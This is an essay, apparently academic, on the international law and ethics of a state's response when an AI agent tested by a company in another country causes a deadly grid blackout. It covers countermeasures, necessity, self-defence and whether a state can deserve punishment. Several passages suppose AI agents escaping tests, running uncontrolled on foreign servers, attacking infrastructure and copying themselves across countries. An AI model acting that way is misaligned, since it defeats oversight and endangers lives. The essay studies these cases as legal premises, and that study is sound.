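The leading award in favour of countermeasures came from a much milder dispute. According to IILJ's *Air Services Agreement Case* (2016), Pan American Airlines planned in 1978 to fly from the American west coast to Paris via London, where passengers would change to a smaller plane. France objected that its air agreement with the United States did not allow the change of plane. French police stopped passengers from leaving a Pan Am plane in Paris, and the American authorities ordered Air France to end its flights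 to Los Angeles. The two governments agreed on arbitration the day before the order was due to take effect.

The arbitrators found that France had broken the agreement and that the American order was lawful. The order would probably have cost the French more than France's refusal cost Pan Am, but the arbitrators also considered the principle at stake, because the United States had similar agreements with many other countries. They admitted that they could judge proportionality only approximately. B could use this reasoning to argue that a country's right to a secure power grid matters more than the damage from one outage.

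But the law limits how a wronged state may respond. Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube in breach of a treaty, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river's water to its own side. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

### Countermeasures in variant 2

Suppose A's regulator ignored the warning, a tribunal would accept that due diligence covers software, and A refuses to pay anything. B could demand reparation, offer talks and then freeze $5 billion that A keeps in B's banks. That is far less than the $40 billion in losses, and B could easily release the money. Spending it would be much harder to defend as reversible.

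A might try to withdraw the money as soon as it heard of the plan. The International Law Commission had this problem in mind when it allowed states to take urgent measures before giving notice. Britain goes further in cases of covert hacking and denies that a state must always give notice, because a warning could reveal what the state's own hackers can do.

A could not end the freeze just by proposing arbitration because, in the Commission's view, a dispute is not before a tribunal until the tribunal exists, and appointing arbitrators can take months. But if the agent had stopped and A had offered full compensation, B could hardly keep the money frozen just to get an apology.

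### Countermeasures taken by mistake

A state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. Suppose B freezes the $5 billion because it believes that A's army ran the model, but it later turns out that thieves ran it from D, as in variant 5. B has then broken its obligations to A and must release the money and compensate A for any loss, however careful its investigators were. A would now be an injured state, entitled to take countermeasures against B.

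According to the International Law Commission, an honest mistake does not excuse wrongful countermeasures. The *Air Services* arbitrators remarked that each state judges its own legal position, but the Commission does not read this as an excuse, since France had broken the agreement and the arbitrators did not need to decide what would have followed if it had not. Early countermeasures are therefore dangerous after an AI incident, because the victim may not yet know who ran the agent. Hugging Face did not know when it announced its break-in.

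### Necessity

B cannot lawfully take countermeasures if nobody has broken a rule. In some of these cases it can instead plead necessity under Article 25, which excuses a state for breaking an obligation if that is its only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The plea fails if the breach seriously harms an essential interest of another country, or if the state contributed substantially to the emergency.

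The plea of necessity may be the most important rule for AI accidents, because the injured state, B, has to show how serious the danger is but not that state A is to blame. An agent that nobody ordered to do harm could be running on a rented server in A without its government knowing. A may not be in breach, and B may not know who operates the agent.

The best-known example of necessity followed an oil spill in 1967, when the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. After other attempts to protect the coast failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. Britain never gave a legal reason, so the episode is better evidence of what governments will tolerate than of the exact rule. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice accepted necessity as part of customary law but rejected Hungary's plea because the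 dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them.

Suppose the agent in the grid case is still running on a server in A and tripping circuit breakers in B. Patients are dying, and B's cyber agency could disable the server remotely. On the French and African Union view of sovereignty, disabling it without A's consent would normally be unlawful, so B would need a justification. B could easily show an essential interest and a grave and imminent peril.

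B would have more trouble showing that it had no other way to protect itself. It must use lawful alternatives even if they are expensive, such as disconnecting the grid's controls from the internet and running it by hand. It should also call A's government and the company that owns the server. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, and a company that knew its agent was killing people might act much faster. B has another way if A can stop the agent within minutes, but its plea becomes strong if nobody in A answers or A refuses.

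Necessity also depends on how much B's response would harm A and whether B contributed to the emergency. Disabling a server that runs only the agent would do little harm to A, but B could not rely on necessity if the same server also dispatched A's ambulances. A minor security flaw in B's grid would probably not defeat the plea, but one that B's officials had ignored for years might. B must do no more than the emergency requires, so it could not use its access to copy the developer's files, just as Britain's need for evidence could not justify sweeping Albania's waters for mines. B might also have to compensate the server's owner.

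Disabling the server must help save the grid. If the agent has already copied itself to machines in six other countries, shutting down the server may achieve nothing, and B could not claim that doing so was the only way to save the grid.

Governments have reason to keep the plea of necessity narrow. Germany invoked it when it invaded Belgium in 1914, and a state that relies on it initially decides for itself whether there is an emergency. Kurosaki calls the plea narrow and contested, and points out that a hidden flaw in an AI model will seldom amount to an imminent peril. Germany and the Netherlands now accept that necessity can justify some cyber operations. Temporarily disabling a server to stop deaths is about the strongest case B could have. Bombing the data centre would be a use of force, which most lawyers think a state can justify only under the separate rules on force.

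### The armed attack threshold

The United Nations Charter bans the use of force between states, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. A state acting in self-defence may do only what is necessary and proportionate to deal with the attack, and must report what it does to the Council at once.

In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice said that an armed attack differs from a lesser use of force in its scale and effects, and that a mere border incident doesn't qualify. Walton cites a count in which only 2.4% of cyber attacks in 2015 took place in war or caused physical damage approaching a use of force. If A's army had deliberately shut down B's grid and killed 2,000 people, most governments would call that an armed attack.

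The blackout in the grid case was an accident, but Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that the legal assessment of force depends on its effects rather than on intention. Australia, Estonia, France and the United States all judge cyber operations mainly by their consequences. Marques adds that AI makes intention an even less useful test, because nobody may be able to reconstruct why a system acted as it did, and that a state deploying such a system should answer for its foreseeable effects. His example is Stuxnet, malware reportedly designed to damage specific industrial equipment, which also spread to other networks.

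This is a good argument for holding a state responsible for its own cyber weapons, but a weaker one for letting the victim use force in return. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice rejected an American claim of self-defence partly because there was no evidence that Iran had aimed its missiles and mines specifically at American ships. Marques also writes about state operations, whereas in variants 1 and 2 a private company was running a test. Most lawyers would not call that an armed attack by anyone.

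Even if an accident can be an armed attack, B's right to use force would last only until A or the company switched off the model, because B would then have no attack left to stop.

### Force against a host state

Private attackers may operate from a country that did not send them. Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, the victim state may use force against them on that country's territory if that country will not or cannot stop them.

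The leading example is Afghanistan. On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda, whose leaders were based there, killed almost 3,000 people in the United States. The Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, refused American demands to hand over Osama bin Laden and asked for evidence of his guilt. On 7 October the United States and Britain began military operations. The United States told the Security Council that the Taliban had let al-Qaeda use Afghanistan as a base and had refused to change this policy. By December the Taliban had lost power.

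Most governments supported the invasion of Afghanistan or did not object. The Security Council had recognised the right of self-defence the day after the 11 September attacks, but it never expressly authorised the invasion. The United States claimed to be defending itself against a continuing threat from al-Qaeda, not punishing Afghanistan for a finished attack.

Critics of the doctrine think that self-defence against a state requires an armed attack by that state. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that Uganda could not justify its military action in the Congo as self-defence, because the rebel attacks it complained of were not the Congo's acts. The court did not decide what a state may do about large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Other critics accept strikes on al-Qaeda's camps but object that overthrowing a government goes beyond stopping an armed group. Mexico and Brazil,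 among others, have warned that the doctrine could become a general licence for intervention. In practice, a powerful state decides for itself that a weaker one is unable to police its territory.

The doctrine helps B very little in the grid case. A is not harbouring a group that wants to attack B, and its government could order the company to stop. The doctrine fits variant 5 better if the thieves in D are deliberately attacking the grid and D refuses to act. Even then, B must show that force is necessary. A remote operation against the server would usually be enough, and a missile would be pointless if the thieves had already moved the model to another country.

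### Mistakes of fact in self-defence

In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The United States claimed self-defence and later paid the families without admitting liability. Several governments, including Britain's and Italy's, seemed to accept that an attack based on this kind of honest mistake might be lawful.

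There is little scholarship on whether a state may be excused for using force in self-defence when it mistakenly believes it has been attacked. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, has tentatively suggested that an honest and objectively reasonable mistake might excuse the state, at least when someone must react on the spot. On a stricter reading of the UN Charter, self-defence is lawful only if there really was an armed attack. *Oil Platforms* gives this reading some support, since the International Court of Justice called the requirement that self-defence be necessary "strict and objective".

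An excuse for reasonable mistakes would oddly leave B liable for wrongly freezing A's money, however careful it had been, but not for wrongly killing A's sailors. The best justification for the difference is that a ship's captain may have seconds to decide, while a finance ministry usually has days. So even if the excuse exists, it should not cover a planned strike on a data centre three days after the blackout.

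A defender's own AI can also make the mistake. Suppose B installs an automatic missile system on its coast, and the system misidentifies one of A's passing warships as an attacker and sinks it. Nobody in B formed a belief about the ship whose reasonableness a court could judge, so the court would have to look at how B built and tested the system. Because these systems are new and known to fail, the burden of proof should be on B. It should at least have to show that it used enough good training data, tested the system in realistic conditions and against other automated systems, and had friendly hackers try to corrupt it.

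If a third state had secretly tampered with the system, B might argue that events were beyond its control, but that argument would fail if ordinary tests would have revealed the tampering. B also could not easily blame chance if its drones and A's drones misread each other's signals and started shooting. A government that deploys armed drones now should expect them to meet other countries' machines, even if such a clash might have seemed unforeseeable in 2015. After any such mistake, B should switch the system off and quickly give A the records, because A will have to decide whether it is under attack.

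### Harm that is over and harm that continues

The table applies these rules to the grid case, assuming that due diligence covers software. B can always protest and use retorsion, so the table lists only what else it may do.

| Variant | The agent has stopped | The agent is still doing damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No official knew | Nothing further against A, unless A should have known | Necessity; countermeasures if A is told and fails to act |
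| 2. The regulator had a warning | Countermeasures if A refuses reparation | Necessity or urgent countermeasures |
| 3. The military commissioned the model | Countermeasures if A breached a duty and refuses reparation | Necessity; countermeasures if A is in breach |
| 4. Someone in C altered an open model | Countermeasures against C only if C breached a duty | Necessity; countermeasures if C is told and fails to act |
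| 5. Thieves ran a stolen model from D | Countermeasures against D only if D breached a duty | Necessity; countermeasures if D is told and fails to act; perhaps force if the attack is deliberate and nothing else will stop it |

In variant 1, B can improve its legal position by giving A good evidence that an agent in A is destroying B's grid. A's officials can then no longer claim ignorance. If they could stop the agent but do nothing, A breaches its own duty, and B may take countermeasures as well as rely on necessity.

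In the Medicare breach, the agent had finished almost three months before Australia heard of it, so there was no peril to avert. It is also doubtful that the United States breached an international obligation. That leaves protest and retorsion as Australia's only safe responses to the American government.

### Force after the event

If the agent has stopped, bombing the data centre where the test took place would be unlawful in all five variants, even if B's voters want it. Countermeasures may not involve force, and the International Law Commission cites a 1970 General Assembly declaration that states must refrain from forcible reprisals. Self-defence does not apply either, because destroying the building would not restore power or save any of the 2,000 victims. If A's own soldiers ran the test, A would owe B far more, but bombing would still be unlawful because B would have no attack to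 stop.

States that carry out reprisals usually call them self-defence. In April 1986 the United States bombed Libya after an attack on a Berlin nightclub used by American soldiers, and said it was acting to prevent further attacks. The General Assembly condemned the bombing that November. B could make a similar claim only if it had evidence that another armed attack was coming, and a general fear that A's companies will have more accidents would not be enough.

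### The complaint of weak states

These measures may not help B much if A is a great power. Expelling A's diplomats won't frighten it, and a trade embargo could hurt B more than A. *Third-party countermeasures*, a study of states that act on behalf of others, reports the common criticism that countermeasures favour the powerful because each state judges for itself when to use them. One of its examples is from 1850, when the British navy blockaded the Greek port of Piraeus to collect compensation for a British subject whose house in Athens had been ransacked by a mob. Greece was too weak to blockade a British port in the same way.

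Modern trade law has not removed the imbalance. The World Trade Organization found that American restrictions on online gambling broke US trade commitments to Antigua and Barbuda, among others. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to suspend obligations to the United States worth $21 million a year. Higher tariffs on American goods would mainly have hurt Antiguans, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend protection for American copyrights and patents instead. Years later the United States had still not complied.

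The usual reply is that the limits protect weak states most. Britain's blockade would be illegal today. If B could use force after every serious accident, so could A, which has many more ways to do harm. The International Law Commission acknowledged that inequality between states makes abuse more likely, and wrote the conditions partly to contain that abuse. This is a good reason to keep the limits, but it leaves B without compensation.

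B's best hope may be help from other states, though the law is unsettled on whether they may suspend their own obligations to A on B's behalf. In 2022 the United States, the EU and others froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine, although Russia had not attacked them. They were able to freeze the reserves because Russia kept so much money in their financial systems. If A were the United States, B would have trouble finding states willing and able to do the same.

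## Whether a state can deserve punishment

B may use countermeasures only to make A comply with its obligations, not to punish A for the blackout. After 2,000 deaths, many people in B would find this hard to accept and would ask who deserves to be punished. Perhaps nobody does, a possibility that philosophers raised about autonomous machines long before companies were running AI agents.

### Harm that nobody controlled

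Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the common view that people are responsible only for what they can control. To have control, a person must know the relevant facts and be free to choose how to act. With an ordinary machine, it's usually clear who has control. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thought machines that learn from experience fit neither case. He imagined a vehicle on Mars that learns which ground is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. Its operator on Earth did not steer it there. Its programmer wrote a sound learning method, but the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered after landing. Matthias thought it unjust to blame either person, and called such cases the responsibility gap.

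Unlike the Mars vehicle, a typical AI model today has finished learning before anyone uses it. But its developer still can't tell from the learned numbers what the model will do. Matthias described the same difficulty with the neural networks of his time.

Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Under strict liability, victims can get compensation even if nobody is to blame. He also conceded in a footnote that the manufacturer of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without properly warning of the dangers. The company in the grid case is in a similar position because it chose to run the test, even though it did not choose the attack on the grid.

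Sparrow (2007) asked in *Killer Robots* whom a court should try if an autonomous weapon deliberately bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, and they could not predict what it would learn. Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer took a risk by sending the weapon into battle, much as he would by firing artillery that might miss. But the more autonomy the weapon had in choosing its targets, the less fair it would be to hold him responsible for its choices.

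The remaining candidate for punishment is the machine itself. An army could dock its wages, lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow assumed that punishment requires the offender to suffer. He could not see how a machine would suffer in a way that a victim's grieving relatives would take seriously. He concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

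Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to control but understand too little to be responsible. This comparison partly undermines his argument. A commander who sends children into battle does a serious wrong whatever they do there, because he chose to use them. People can likewise be to blame for releasing an agent they can't control, even if they aren't to blame for each thing it does.

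### Danaher's retribution gap

John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), pointed out that compensating the victims of a machine doesn't give people anyone to punish. He argued as follows:

1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people want to blame and punish that agent or someone responsible for it.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more such outcomes.
3. So people will want to punish robots, or the people who made them.
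4. Neither the robots nor their makers will be fit targets for this blame.
5. If people want someone to punish and no one is a fit target, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will open a retribution gap.

Danaher supports the claim about blame with experiments in which people punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and match the penalty to the offender's guilt. Robots will very likely cause more harm as they do more work, even if each one is safer than a person. He mentions a robot that killed a worker at a German car factory in 2015.

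Premise 4 is the most disputed. Danaher thinks people deserve punishment only if they intended the harm, recklessly ignored the risk of it or were grossly negligent rather than merely careless. Robots probably lack the beliefs and intentions this requires. Their makers are capable of both, but may not have expected what the robot did. Any blame they bear may be spread thinly over a large team in which no one controlled the final product.

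One objection is that building such a machine at all may be reckless. Danaher replies that people don't usually blame inventors for every misuse of a useful device, and that it would be unfair to punish designers for behaviour they couldn't reasonably have expected. This reply works when the behaviour is a surprise, but not when a developer has watched its agents escape from tests, knows that the next test has the same weakness and runs it anyway. Danaher allows for such cases, since he claims only that blame becomes difficult as robots grow more independent.

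The gap in the grid case therefore depends on what the company knew. If its managers had ignored repeated warnings, they could deserve severe punishment, though less than people who set out to kill 2,000 strangers. If they had taken every precaution experts recommended, perhaps nobody would deserve punishment.

A strict believer in retribution could answer that the second case contains no gap. Retribution requires that guilty people get what they deserve, and here no guilty person goes free. Danaher accepts this, but thinks the unsatisfied desire to punish is still dangerous because people may turn on someone innocent or lose faith in the law. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, near Phoenix. In a nearby city, people threw rocks at self-driving vans belonging to a different company, Waymo, and slashed their tyres, apparently at least partly in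 retaliation.

Steven Kraaijeveld argues in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) that the intuitions behind the desire for retribution are an unreliable guide to what anyone deserves, so people should learn to control them when a robot causes harm. That seems right as advice to an individual, but a government facing an angry public the day after a blackout can't wait for its voters to change their intuitions.

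### The home state as a substitute

Some philosophers would fill the gap by deciding in advance who will be held responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Others would make a company's senior managers answer for its robots as military commanders answer for their troops. Danaher warns that such rules can punish people who don't deserve it. His example is the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed in 1946 for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and Yamashita said he hadn't known of the crimes.

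A person can volunteer for a duty to pay, explain or resign, but volunteering can't make him guilty. If A's president had promised to answer for every AI accident, B could hold him to that promise without believing he had done anything wrong.

State A would make a tempting substitute for the company or its managers. B's voters have heard of it, it has money and its government will still exist in ten years. B may also have ways of hurting A that it does not have of hurting an engineer. None of this shows that A deserves to be hurt, so anyone who wants to punish A needs an argument like this one:

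1. States are agents.
2. Agents can be culpable, meaning that they can deserve blame for what they do.
3. Culpable agents deserve punishment.
4. So a culpable state deserves punishment.

Even if all this is true, B must also show that A was in fact culpable for the blackout.

### Whether states are agents

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be an agent if it forms judgements and aims and acts on them consistently. They also argue that its judgements can't always be those of a majority of its members. Suppose three officials in A must decide whether to stop the company's test. Their rule is to stop it only if the model could get out and the precautions are too weak.

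| | Could the model get out? | Are the precautions too weak? | Stop the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Official 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each official's views are consistent, but the majority views contradict one another. Two of the three officials think the model could get out, two think the precautions are too weak, and two want the test to go ahead. The regulator must either stop a test that most of its members would allow or allow it against its own findings. To be consistent, it needs a procedure that doesn't simply adopt the majority view on every question.

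This also shows why someone might blame an institution as well as its staff. All three officials may have been honest and careful, but the regulator could still have badly mishandled the case because nobody compared the findings with the decision.

Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, argued in 2001 that many states are moral agents because they can deliberate, carry out their decisions and outlast any particular government. She excluded "quasi-states", which have a seat at the United Nations but lack working institutions. State A has a regulator and an army that can follow policy, so it would qualify as a moral agent in all three variants in which the company tests its own model.

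A sceptic can reply that only human beings act and that "A decided" is shorthand for what some of them did. This is a serious view in philosophy. If it is correct, B should look for guilty officials rather than blame the state.

### Culpability in variants 1, 2 and 3

List and Pettit set three conditions for holding a group responsible. The group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes.

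In variant 1, A might have breached its duty of due diligence by having no way to learn of the danger. But Danaher's standard for deserved punishment requires recklessness or gross negligence. A would meet it only in an extreme version of that variant, for example if ministers had abolished incident reporting because they didn't want to hear bad news.

A comes closest to being culpable in variant 2, where its regulator had a warning. As with due diligence, an honest mistake after a competent review is much less serious than a decision to put foreigners at risk to stay ahead of a rival. Who received the warning also matters. If only one inspector saw it, the state in some sense had the information, but its leaders had made no choice about it. The fault would then lie in how A had organised its regulator.

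The military's contract in variant 3 makes A look guiltier than it may be, because the military did not want to harm B. A would be culpable if officers had asked for a model that could attack power grids and then ignored how the company contained it. Without such evidence, A may deserve less blame in variant 3 than in variant 2, even though it is more closely connected to the company.

### Whether a state can suffer

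It may be impossible to punish even a culpable state. Sparrow rejected punishing machines because they can't suffer in the right way, and the same seems true of states. When A pays a fine, A itself feels nothing, but some people in A do. List argued in 2018 that groups have no conscious experience, though he thinks they are agents.

Danaher's definition is less demanding, since he counts a setback to interests as punishment. A has interests in its money, its territory and its standing among other states, and B could damage these. On this definition it makes sense to speak of punishing a state, and many people who accept fines for companies already think this way about organisations. But Danaher observes that people are seldom satisfied when only the organisation is punished. After the 2008 financial crisis, the public wanted individual bankers to suffer as well as their banks, and B's voters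 might likewise want A's ministers to suffer.

People who think punishment is justified only by its good effects would reject the third premise for states and individuals alike, because they don't think guilt alone justifies making anyone suffer. They would ask whether hurting A would make governments more careful with dangerous tests, a question that has little to do with what A deserves.

### The citizens who would pay

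The main objection to punishing states is that their citizens suffer most of the harm. Suppose state A has 100 million people and owes state B $20 billion because A's regulator failed, an average of $200 per person. If B demands another $60 billion as punishment, the average rises to $800.

The $20 billion covers real damage in B, so if A's citizens don't pay it, the victims have to bear the loss, and the victims had even less to do with A's regulator than A's citizens did. Nobody has to lose the other $60 billion unless B insists on it, and B's only ground for insisting would be that A deserves to lose the money. The people who would lose it include A's infants and those who campaigned for stricter AI laws.

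A fine on state A reaches its citizens through taxes and worse public services, and most of them can't easily leave. Defenders of state punishment can reply that all punishment hurts bystanders, since prison separates a burglar from his children and a company's fine reduces what its shareholders own. But the court doesn't punish the burglar's children, and shareholders can sell their shares. Erskine, though she regards states as moral agents, has warned that punishing them could harm innocent people.

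In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), David Miller defends making citizens share some of these costs. He describes a firm controlled by its employees that pollutes a river. A minority wanted a cleaner process but lost the vote. Miller thinks they should still help pay for the damage, because they had a fair chance to influence the decision and they benefit from belonging to the firm. He thinks nations can resemble the firm in this way. But he separates responsibility for the costs of an outcome from moral blame, so his argument supports the $20 billion in the example but not the $60 billion.

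Avia Pasternak reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021). She argues that citizens who take part in their state willingly, rather than having membership forced on them, may fairly share its burdens even if they opposed the policy that caused the harm. Many citizens of democracies would qualify, but members of a group that the state persecutes may not, and most subjects of a dictatorship would not.

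In *Not In Their Name* (2019), Holly Lawford-Smith denies that ordinary citizens are culpable for what their states do. A voter has almost no control over a particular decision, and in her view the agent that makes it includes the people who work for the state but not ordinary citizens. In variant 2, her view would direct blame towards the regulator and the officials above it. Her argument is persuasive about blame, but it doesn't show that citizens should never pay, because people often pay for things that aren't their fault, as taxpayers do when a public hospital injures a patient.

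Dictatorships are the hardest case. Iraq paid $52.4 billion through a UN commission to compensate for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, mostly out of oil revenue. It finished in 2022, almost 19 years after the fall of Saddam Hussein, who had ordered the invasion. Most Iraqis had had no say in it, and some of those who paid hadn't been born. On Pasternak's account, making them pay is hard to justify. But if Iraqis had paid nothing, people in Kuwait who had lost their homes would have had to bear the losses from a war they hadn't chosen either.

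If A were a dictatorship, B could make reparations less unfair by first claiming property that the rulers had taken for themselves, and by collecting the rest slowly enough that A could still run its schools and hospitals. These measures wouldn't justify also punishing people who had never been able to vote their government out.

### The rise and fall of state crimes

International lawyers once came close to recognising crimes by states. Roberto Ago, an Italian lawyer who later led the International Law Commission's work on state responsibility, suggested the idea in 1939. In 1976 the Commission unanimously adopted draft Article 19, which separated "international crimes" from a state's lesser wrongs. The draft's examples of crimes, which the Commission repeated in a footnote to its 2001 commentary, were serious breaches of the rules against aggression, colonial domination by force, slavery,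 genocide, apartheid, and massive pollution of the atmosphere or the seas.

Pollution is the example closest to the grid case, because private companies may cause it and a state may carelessly allow it. But Article 19 would probably not have covered a single accident in variant 2, because the article required a serious breach of an obligation essential to the international community.

The article came with no criminal procedure and named no court to try an accused state, and the complete 1996 draft attached few special consequences to a crime. The International Law Commission asked governments to comment by 1 January 1998 and put the Australian lawyer James Crawford in charge of the revision, according to its *Draft report* (1998). Several governments, including those of Britain, France and the United States, opposed the idea of state crimes.

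In *Premier rapport sur la responsabilité des Etats*, Crawford (1998) examined whether international law recognised the criminal responsibility of states. He thought that a system of state crimes would need precise definitions, an investigator, a fair trial, suitable penalties and a way for a convicted state to clear its name. States had created none of these. At the International Law Commission's *2539th Meeting* (1998), one member, Mr Goco, said it was not enough to assert that states could commit crimes.

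The precedents after the Second World War also counted against Article 19. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted German leaders, but neither it nor the Tokyo tribunal tried a state. The Nuremberg judges wrote that crimes against international law "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". Supporters of Article 19 answered that aggression and apartheid require the institutions of a whole state, so convicting a few leaders misses part of the wrong. Their argument has some force as a reason to condemn a state, but it doesn't show how to punish one fairly.

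The Commission dropped the word "crime" and in 2001 adopted two articles on serious breaches of peremptory norms, the few rules that allow no exceptions. A breach is serious if it is gross or systematic. Other states must then cooperate to end it by lawful means, refuse to recognise the resulting situation as lawful and give no help in maintaining it. No state recognised Iraq's claimed annexation of Kuwait, for example. The Commission admitted that the duty to cooperate might go beyond existing law.

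None of these consequences is a penalty. They would not arise in variant 2 anyway, because due diligence over private companies is not generally accepted as a peremptory norm. If A had deliberately used the model to attack B, the ban on aggression might apply.

An older theory would have given B more freedom. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen thought the main legal consequence of a wrong was the injured state's power to apply a coercive sanction, which the wrongdoer could avoid by making reparation. Under his theory, a state that felt wronged could start with force and negotiate afterwards. The International Law Commission mentions this view in its draft commentary, but records that a broader one prevailed, in which a wrong can have various consequences depending on the circumstances.

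### Punitive damages between states

Some domestic courts can order a company to pay punitive damages, but international courts have refused to order states to pay them. In *Velásquez Rodríguez* (1989), the family of a student who had disappeared in Honduras asked for punitive damages against the government. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights awarded compensation, but held that punitive damages were not part of international law at that time. The International Law Commission took the same position in 2001, writing that compensation is not meant to punish the responsible state.

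The most awkward precedent is the *I'm Alone*, a Canadian ship that was smuggling alcohol when the US Coast Guard sank it in 1929. Two commissioners, one from each country, awarded nothing for the ship or its cargo because Americans had in effect owned and controlled it. But in 1935 they recommended that the United States apologise to Canada and pay $25,000 for the wrong, as well as about $26,000 for the captain and crew. Some lawyers have read the $25,000 as a penalty, but it is easier to understand as a way of showing that the apology was serious, and it was a trivial sum for the United States.

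Punitive damages might make sense if they deterred states from taking risks with other countries' people. But an impartial court would have to set them, and no such court has automatic power over all states. In practice, strong governments would demand them from weak ones and refuse to pay any themselves.

### Condemnation without punishment

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) that punishment differs from other unpleasant treatment because it also expresses condemnation. A parking fine and a prison sentence both hurt, but only the prison sentence marks the offender as having done something shameful. If B's people most need to see the offender condemned, B may be able to achieve that without inflicting suffering.

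International law has a remedy, called satisfaction, for injuries that money can't make good. It can be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology, but it may not humiliate the responsible state. A court's finding can also be enough, as in the *Bosnian Genocide* case, where the International Court of Justice treated its own declaration that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide as appropriate satisfaction. Such a finding blames a government for its conduct without taking anything from its citizens.

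An obvious objection to condemning a state is that words alone do little. In July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. Under a settlement that the UN Secretary-General drew up in 1986, France formally apologised and paid New Zealand $7 million. Two of its agents were to spend three years on a Pacific atoll, but France brought both home early. In 1990 arbitrators declared that France had breached its obligations, and considered this public condemnation appropriate satisfaction. They did not order France to send the agents back, but recommended that it put $2 million into a fund for friendly relations between the two countries.

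An apology means more when it comes with a change that requires some sacrifice. In *LaGrand* (2001), Germany complained that Arizona had executed two German brothers after the authorities failed to tell them of their right to contact their consulate. The United States had apologised, but the International Court of Justice said that an apology would not be enough in other cases where Germans faced long detention or severe penalties. The court accepted an American programme of training and instructions for officials as an assurance against repetition. The programme did not fully work, and in 2008 Texas executed a Mexican citizen in defiance of a later ruling by the court on the same right.

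B should therefore ask for promises it can check. In variant 2, it could demand that A admit its regulator had a warning, publish the file, apologise to the families and let independent inspectors examine high-risk tests before they start. These steps would embarrass A's government and slow its companies, but would burden A's ordinary citizens very little.

In variant 1, A may have nothing to confess. If so, a forced admission of guilt would be false, though A could still express sorrow, help restore power and tighten its rules. B would learn more from the company's logs than from a forced admission. If the logs or the regulator's file showed that particular people had knowingly accepted the danger, A's prosecutors could charge them under A's law without making the rest of the country suffer.

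## Why states retaliate for accidents, and what has stopped them

Even if A has nothing to confess and B has no legal ground for countermeasures, B's government may still decide to hurt A. It could have any of four motives:

- It believes that A shut down the grid on purpose.
- Its voters want revenge, whatever its ministers believe.
- It accepts that the blackout was an accident but wants to deter A and other states from allowing another one.
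- It already wanted to act against A, and the blackout gives it a pretext.

Evidence affects these motives differently. If A hands over logs showing that a test went wrong, B's ministers may stop believing it was an attack, and some of their voters may calm down. But a government that wants to deter can accept everything in the logs and still impose sanctions, and one that wants a pretext has a reason to ignore them.

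Governments often misjudge each other's intent. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that they tend to see other states as more united and deliberate than they are. Officials know how muddled their own ministries can be, but when another government is muddled, they see only the results. B's leaders would be especially likely to make this mistake if A had recently threatened them, or if A's military had commissioned the model, as in variant 3.

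Deterring accidents makes some sense, because a government that loses nothing when its companies harm foreigners has little reason to inspect them. But a threat can only influence what officials can foresee and control, so it would achieve more in variant 2 than in variant 1. It can also backfire. If B punishes A for every accident that comes to light, A and its companies will try to keep accidents secret. And if B responds to accidents as harshly as to attacks, its threats give A no extra reason to refrain from attacking.

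### Revenge in surveys and experiments

For B's leaders, the practical question about Danaher's retribution gap is whether the desire to punish leads to support for force.

In *War and Revenge* (2015), Rachel Stein used the death penalty as a sign of how far a country's citizens accept revenge. She found that democracies that kept it after 1945 were more likely to start using force against other states than democracies that had abolished it. She argues that leaders win over vengeful citizens by presenting a war as deserved punishment. The death penalty is a rough measure, however. The United States has kept it and has often used force abroad, but it also has a global military and many allies to defend, and statistical controls can only partly separate such causes.

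In *Revenge in US Public Support for War against Iraq* (2017), Peter Liberman and Linda Skitka used survey data to find that Americans with a stronger wish to avenge the attacks of 11 September 2001 were more likely to favour war on Iraq, even allowing for how dangerous they thought Iraq was. Iraq had not carried out the attacks, but in a Washington Post poll of August 2003, 69% of respondents thought it likely that Saddam Hussein had been personally involved. This is worrying for A because it suggests that people can direct their anger at a country they already dislike. The study can't fully prove cause and effect, since people who favoured the war for other reasons may have come to see it as revenge.

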